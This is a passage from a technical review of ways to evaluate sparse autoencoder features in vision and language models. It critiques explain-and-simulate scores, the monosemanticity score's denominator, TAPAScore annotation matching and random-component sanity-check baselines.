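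Six of the 20 test images had real activations of zero everywhere, so no correlation could be calculated for them. For each of the other 14, Chiaburu and colleagues compared how well Gemma and people predicted the activations. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95 percent interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Images that were easy for Gemma tended to be easy for people too, but the interval is so wide that the relationship could be anywhere from very weak to strong.

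The small number of features is a bigger problem than the small number of images. The score is meant to rank features by how well someone can explain them, and two features can hardly test a ranking. Both were also easy cases, one for branches and one for water. Gemma scored 0.66 on branches and 0.88 on water, while people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. These results are encouraging, especially since Gemma read captions while people saw the pictures. But a feature that nobody can name would have been a better test of whether the score falls when it should.

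In their written answers, most participants named the branches and the water, even though all the photographs were of birds. Printing the activations on the image seems to have protected them from the contextual bias that led models to explain a branch feature as a bird.

### Twenty-seven SAEs, most of them not sparse

Chiaburu and colleagues trained three kinds of SAE on DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on class labels. They used three image sets: CUB-200 (200 bird species), 100 ImageNet classes, and Caltech101 (objects). This gives 27 combinations, each with a dictionary of 12,288 features. One kind of SAE uses matching pursuit, which picks the best-fitting feature, subtracts its contribution from the activation vector, and repeats this on the remainder. In this study it did so 100 times.

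| SAE | Features active per patch | R² | Explain-and-simulate score, range | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | about 6,100 (50%) | 0.93–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 | 0.26 |
| TopK | about 2,400 (20%) | 0.90–0.99 | 0.02–0.16 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | about 100 (0.8%) | 0.89–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 | 0.35 |

The second column matters most. The activation vectors have at most 768 entries, so the ReLU SAEs use about eight times as many active features as the vector has dimensions, and the TopK SAEs use about three times as many. A high R² is therefore unsurprising, and there is little reason to expect the features to be readable.

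The ReLU SAEs probably ended up this way because their L1 penalty was very weak (λ = 0.00001) and their encoder included batch normalisation, which initially centres each feature's scores on zero. ReLU then lets through roughly half of the scores, and such a small penalty does little to change that during training.

Fry's SAE had 26 active features out of 65,536, and Ferrando and colleagues' had 25 out of 8,192. Of the three kinds here, only the matching-pursuit SAEs are nearly that sparse, and they also have the highest average score. We can therefore infer little from the low scores of the other two about the dictionaries in the rest of the literature. But sparsity can't fully explain the scores, since the TopK SAEs are sparser than the ReLU ones and score much worse.

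The scores also cover only the 200 features per SAE with the highest average activation, or 1.6 percent of the dictionary. This selection favours features that are active on nearly every input, and these may be unusually hard to describe.

### The monosemanticity score

A different approach skips the explanation and measures whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, by Pach, Karthik and colleagues, introduced the monosemanticity score for this purpose. It takes N images and computes the cosine similarity s_nm of every pair with a separate image encoder, usually DINOv2. It then rescales the feature's activations so that they run from 0 to 1, and weights each pair by the product of its two rescaled activations ã:

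$$\text{MS}_k = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{n} \sum_{m \neq n} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m \, s_{nm}$$

Pairs in which both images strongly activate the feature are meant to count most. The similarity is high if these images all show koalas, and lower if half show mobile phones and half show rulers.

Pach and colleagues tested the score against human judgment on Mechanical Turk, using 1,000 questions and 71 participants. Each question showed the top images for two features and asked which set looked more focused on a single thing. Three people answered each question, and the majority agreed with the score 79 percent of the time. Agreement was 94 percent when the two scores differed by more than 0.8, but only 56 percent, barely above chance, when they differed by less than 0.1. The score therefore separates very clear features from very unclear ones well but ranks features of similar quality poorly.

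This study is much larger than Chiaburu and colleagues', but it validates something narrower, because participants judged whether the pictures looked alike. A good feature can have pictures that don't. CLIP's accident feature, for example, covers both photographs and cartoons. DINOv2 has no known counterpart to this feature, so a score based on DINOv2 similarities would probably be low just because the feature is abstract.

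On CLIP, the highest score among the original neurons was 0.01 at every layer tested. The highest score among SAE features was between 0.57 and 0.86 in dictionaries as wide as the layer, and 1.00 in the widest dictionaries. Having more features can't explain the gap at equal width, but it could explain part of the further increase in wider dictionaries, because the maximum of a larger set tends to be higher.

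### A missing denominator

The printed formula doesn't fit these results because it divides by the number of all pairs, including those with a weight of zero. Suppose a feature is fully active on 10 koala images out of 1,000 images and inactive on the rest, and each pair of koala images has a similarity of 0.9. The formula gives a score of 0.00008, while a weighted average, which divides by the total weight, gives 0.9. The formula can't produce a score of 1.00 for a feature that is inactive on most images, so Pach and colleagues presumably divided by the total weight when they computed their results.

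Chiaburu and colleagues used the printed version. Their average scores range from 0.0004 to 0.106, while they put comparable scores in the original study at roughly 0.1 to 0.6. They point out that they trained on patches and Pach and colleagues trained on whole images, but the denominator in the printed version seems a simpler explanation for the lower scores.

Without the correct denominator, the score mostly measures how often a feature is active. The average score is 0.040 for the ReLU SAEs, 0.022 for TopK and 0.006 for matching pursuit, which is also their order from most to least dense. In a separate test on four layers of DINOv2, the ordinary entries of the activation vector scored higher than the SAE's features at every layer, the opposite of what Pach and colleagues found on CLIP. Those entries are active on almost every image, so the printed formula gives them higher scores.

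Chiaburu and colleagues also varied the encoder they used to measure similarity between images, using ViT for the SAEs on DINOv2, SigLIP for those on ViT, and DINOv2 for those on SigLIP. The SAEs on ViT scored highest in all nine comparisons that kept the kind of SAE and the images the same. They were also the only ones measured with SigLIP, so the difference may come from SigLIP.

### Does the disagreement show that no single measure suffices?

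Chiaburu and colleagues found that the monosemanticity score doesn't track the explain-and-simulate score. Across their 27 published averages, the correlation is about −0.3. Because of how they computed the monosemanticity score, this result is weak evidence about whether the two measures would agree if both worked as intended.

They compared these two measures with five others and found that only three pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.6, all between measures of the dictionary's structure. They conclude that no measure that works without reference data is enough to verify that a vision SAE is interpretable.

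The conclusion is probably right, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. R², one of the five measures, was never meant to measure interpretability, so there is no reason to expect it to agree with a measure that is. Connectivity, the share of feature pairs that are ever active on the same image, equals 1.0000 in 23 of the 27 cases, so it varies too little to correlate with much. Coherence is the highest similarity between any two directions in the dictionary, so one duplicated feature among 12,288 is enough to determine it.

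Comparing averages over whole dictionaries also doesn't show whether the same features within a dictionary score well on both measures, which matters most to someone reading features. Computing the corrected monosemanticity score for the 200 features in each SAE that have an explain-and-simulate score would show this.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that either measure was right, because both could give high scores for the same superficial property. The better argument for Chiaburu and colleagues' conclusion is that each measure has a known weakness. The captions miss abstract features, image similarity gives those features low scores, and reconstruction doesn't measure meaning at all. Checking the measures requires images whose content is already known.

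### Features against human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used labels that people had already attached to images. CUB-200 has labels for 312 attributes of birds, such as belly pattern, and COCO has them for objects in everyday scenes. The researchers trained four kinds of SAE on whole-image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2, with 128 to 4,096 features.

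Each attribute is matched with the feature whose active images come closest to the images labelled with that attribute. The measure of the match is the F1 score, which is twice the number of images that have both the label and the active feature, divided by the number of images with the label plus the number with the active feature. Suppose 100 images are labelled as having a striped belly, and a feature is active on 80 images, 60 of which have that label. The F1 score is 120 / 180, or about 0.67.

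An SAE may split an attribute over several features, so the method also allows small groups, usually of up to three. After choosing the best feature, it removes the labelled images that feature covers and looks for the feature that best covers the rest. If a second feature is active on 30 of the 40 remaining striped birds and nothing else, the pair is active on 110 images, 90 of them striped birds, and the F1 score rises to 180 / 210, or about 0.86. Groups matched the labels better than single features for every kind of SAE.

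A match is still only a correlation, as with the birch feature in the earlier blue jay example. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, for example by changing a bird's belly from solid to striped while keeping its pose. For COCO images, they removed an object from the scene. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand.

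They then test whether the matched features switch on and off as they should. Let Δ_add be the average change in activity, counted as on or off, for the features matched to the attribute that the edit adds, and Δ_rem the same for the attribute it removes. The score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{add} - \Delta_{rem}$$

If the "striped" features switch on in 40 percent of the pairs and the "solid" features switch off in 30 percent, with no changes the other way, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. Because activity is counted only as on or off, a feature that drops from 5 to 0.1 counts as unchanged, so the score may miss some correct responses.

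Klotz and colleagues change the picture and observe the feature, the reverse of Stevens and colleagues' method, which changed a feature and observed the output. Changing the picture tests a label directly, because a label is a claim about what activates the feature.

### Which measures can recognise an untrained SAE?

Klotz and colleagues computed several measures on trained SAEs, an SAE with random weights, and random activations. A useful measure should be clearly lower for the last two.

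The F1 match dropped clearly on both datasets, and TAPAScore fell to almost zero. The monosemanticity score, averaged over all features, was nearly the same in all three conditions. A measure of how well the SAE preserves each image's nearest neighbours was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the monosemanticity score was not designed to rate a whole SAE. Pach and colleagues' main comparison uses the highest-scoring feature, and a few excellent features could have little effect on an average over the dictionary. So the result doesn't contradict the Mechanical Turk study, but it is a good reason not to choose between SAEs by their average monosemanticity.

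For TopK SAEs on CLIP's vectors for CUB-200, the F1 match kept improving as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, even after subtracting the match that an untrained SAE of the same size achieves, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries contained features that fit the labels better but responded less reliably when the attribute itself changed. On COCO, the match also tended to improve with size while TAPAScore declined in the largest dictionaries, except with Matryoshka SAEs, which did best at 2,048. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes.

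Their largest dictionary is smaller than almost any other dictionary described so far, and these SAEs were trained only on CUB-200 or COCO. It is unclear whether 49,152 features would be too many for an SAE trained on ImageNet. Feature splitting could explain the decline. For example, a large dictionary might have separate features for stripes on different species, and the matched group of three might cover only some of them.

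The method's main limit is that it can find only features for attributes people have labelled. Features for taxidermy or France would get no credit, however clear they are. With at most three features per attribute, the 312 attributes can involve no more than 936 features, so most of a large dictionary goes unexamined. The scores therefore measure whether an SAE contains features for known attributes, but not what share of its features are meaningful. On the known attributes, every SAE scored well below a linear classifier trained on the same vectors, so the SAEs fail to isolate some of the information in the vectors.

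Whole-image labels also can't show whether a feature is active in the right place. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) compares features with labels patch by patch, using ADE20K and COCO-Stuff, two datasets with human-labelled pixels. It chooses settings on ADE20K and tests them on COCO-Stuff without further tuning, to guard against settings that suit only one dataset.

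### SAEs with random parts

An untrained SAE is an easy baseline to beat. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made harder ones by fixing one part of the SAE at random values and training the rest. Their measurements are on language models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They used three versions:

- Frozen decoder: the feature directions stay random.
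- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.
- Frozen encoder: the vectors that determine what activates each feature stay random.

The best of these came close to fully trained SAEs. The baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability and the trained SAE scored 0.90 on a version of Paulo and colleagues' detection test, where guessing gives 0.5. The table shows other results for one kind of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2. Probing measures how well the single most informative feature predicts a property of the text. Causal editing measures whether changing features alters one fact in the model's answers and leaves others intact.

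| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAEs throughout, although Korznikov and colleagues write that the baselines "match" them. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but does badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on editing but does worse on probing. Across both models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

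The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 allows a perpendicular component of 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can point that component at a real feature and reach a similarity of 0.6 to it, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a direction has essentially no chance of reaching 0.8 with a given feature, but this doesn't rule out 0.6. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the perpendicular component to 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681.

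The high interpretability scores have a similar explanation. The encoder determines what activates a feature, and both decoder baselines train the encoder freely, so a feature can respond to something recognisable even if its direction is random. Freezing the encoder tests this explanation directly, and only about 30 percent of features then scored above 0.7.

The narrower claim holds despite these objections. Trained SAEs usually win, but often by so little that a good score on these tests doesn't prove that an SAE has found the features a model uses. In an experiment that supports this, Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some of them much rarer than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all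 of them common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the rare features, such as the hospital watermark in the earlier example.

Korznikov and colleagues also address the objection that an SAE might represent a concept with a group of features instead of one. When they probed with five features, the best baseline still came within 3 to 8 percent of the trained SAE. They describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

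For vision, they gave only example images and no scores. They compared rarely active features from SAEs that Joseph and colleagues had trained on layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of CLIP with those from SAEs with entirely random weights, looking at images from four levels of activation, not just the highest. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 were clearer than the random ones, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. Most studies of vision SAEs use later layers, where the difference might be larger.

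Klotz and colleagues' results come closest to an answer for vision, because TAPAScore separated trained SAEs from an untrained one by a wide margin. But their untrained SAE, which had learned nothing, is a weaker baseline than the frozen versions, which learn everything except one part. Training the three frozen versions on CLIP or DINOv2 and scoring them on the edited bird pictures would show whether the margin holds against the stronger baseline.
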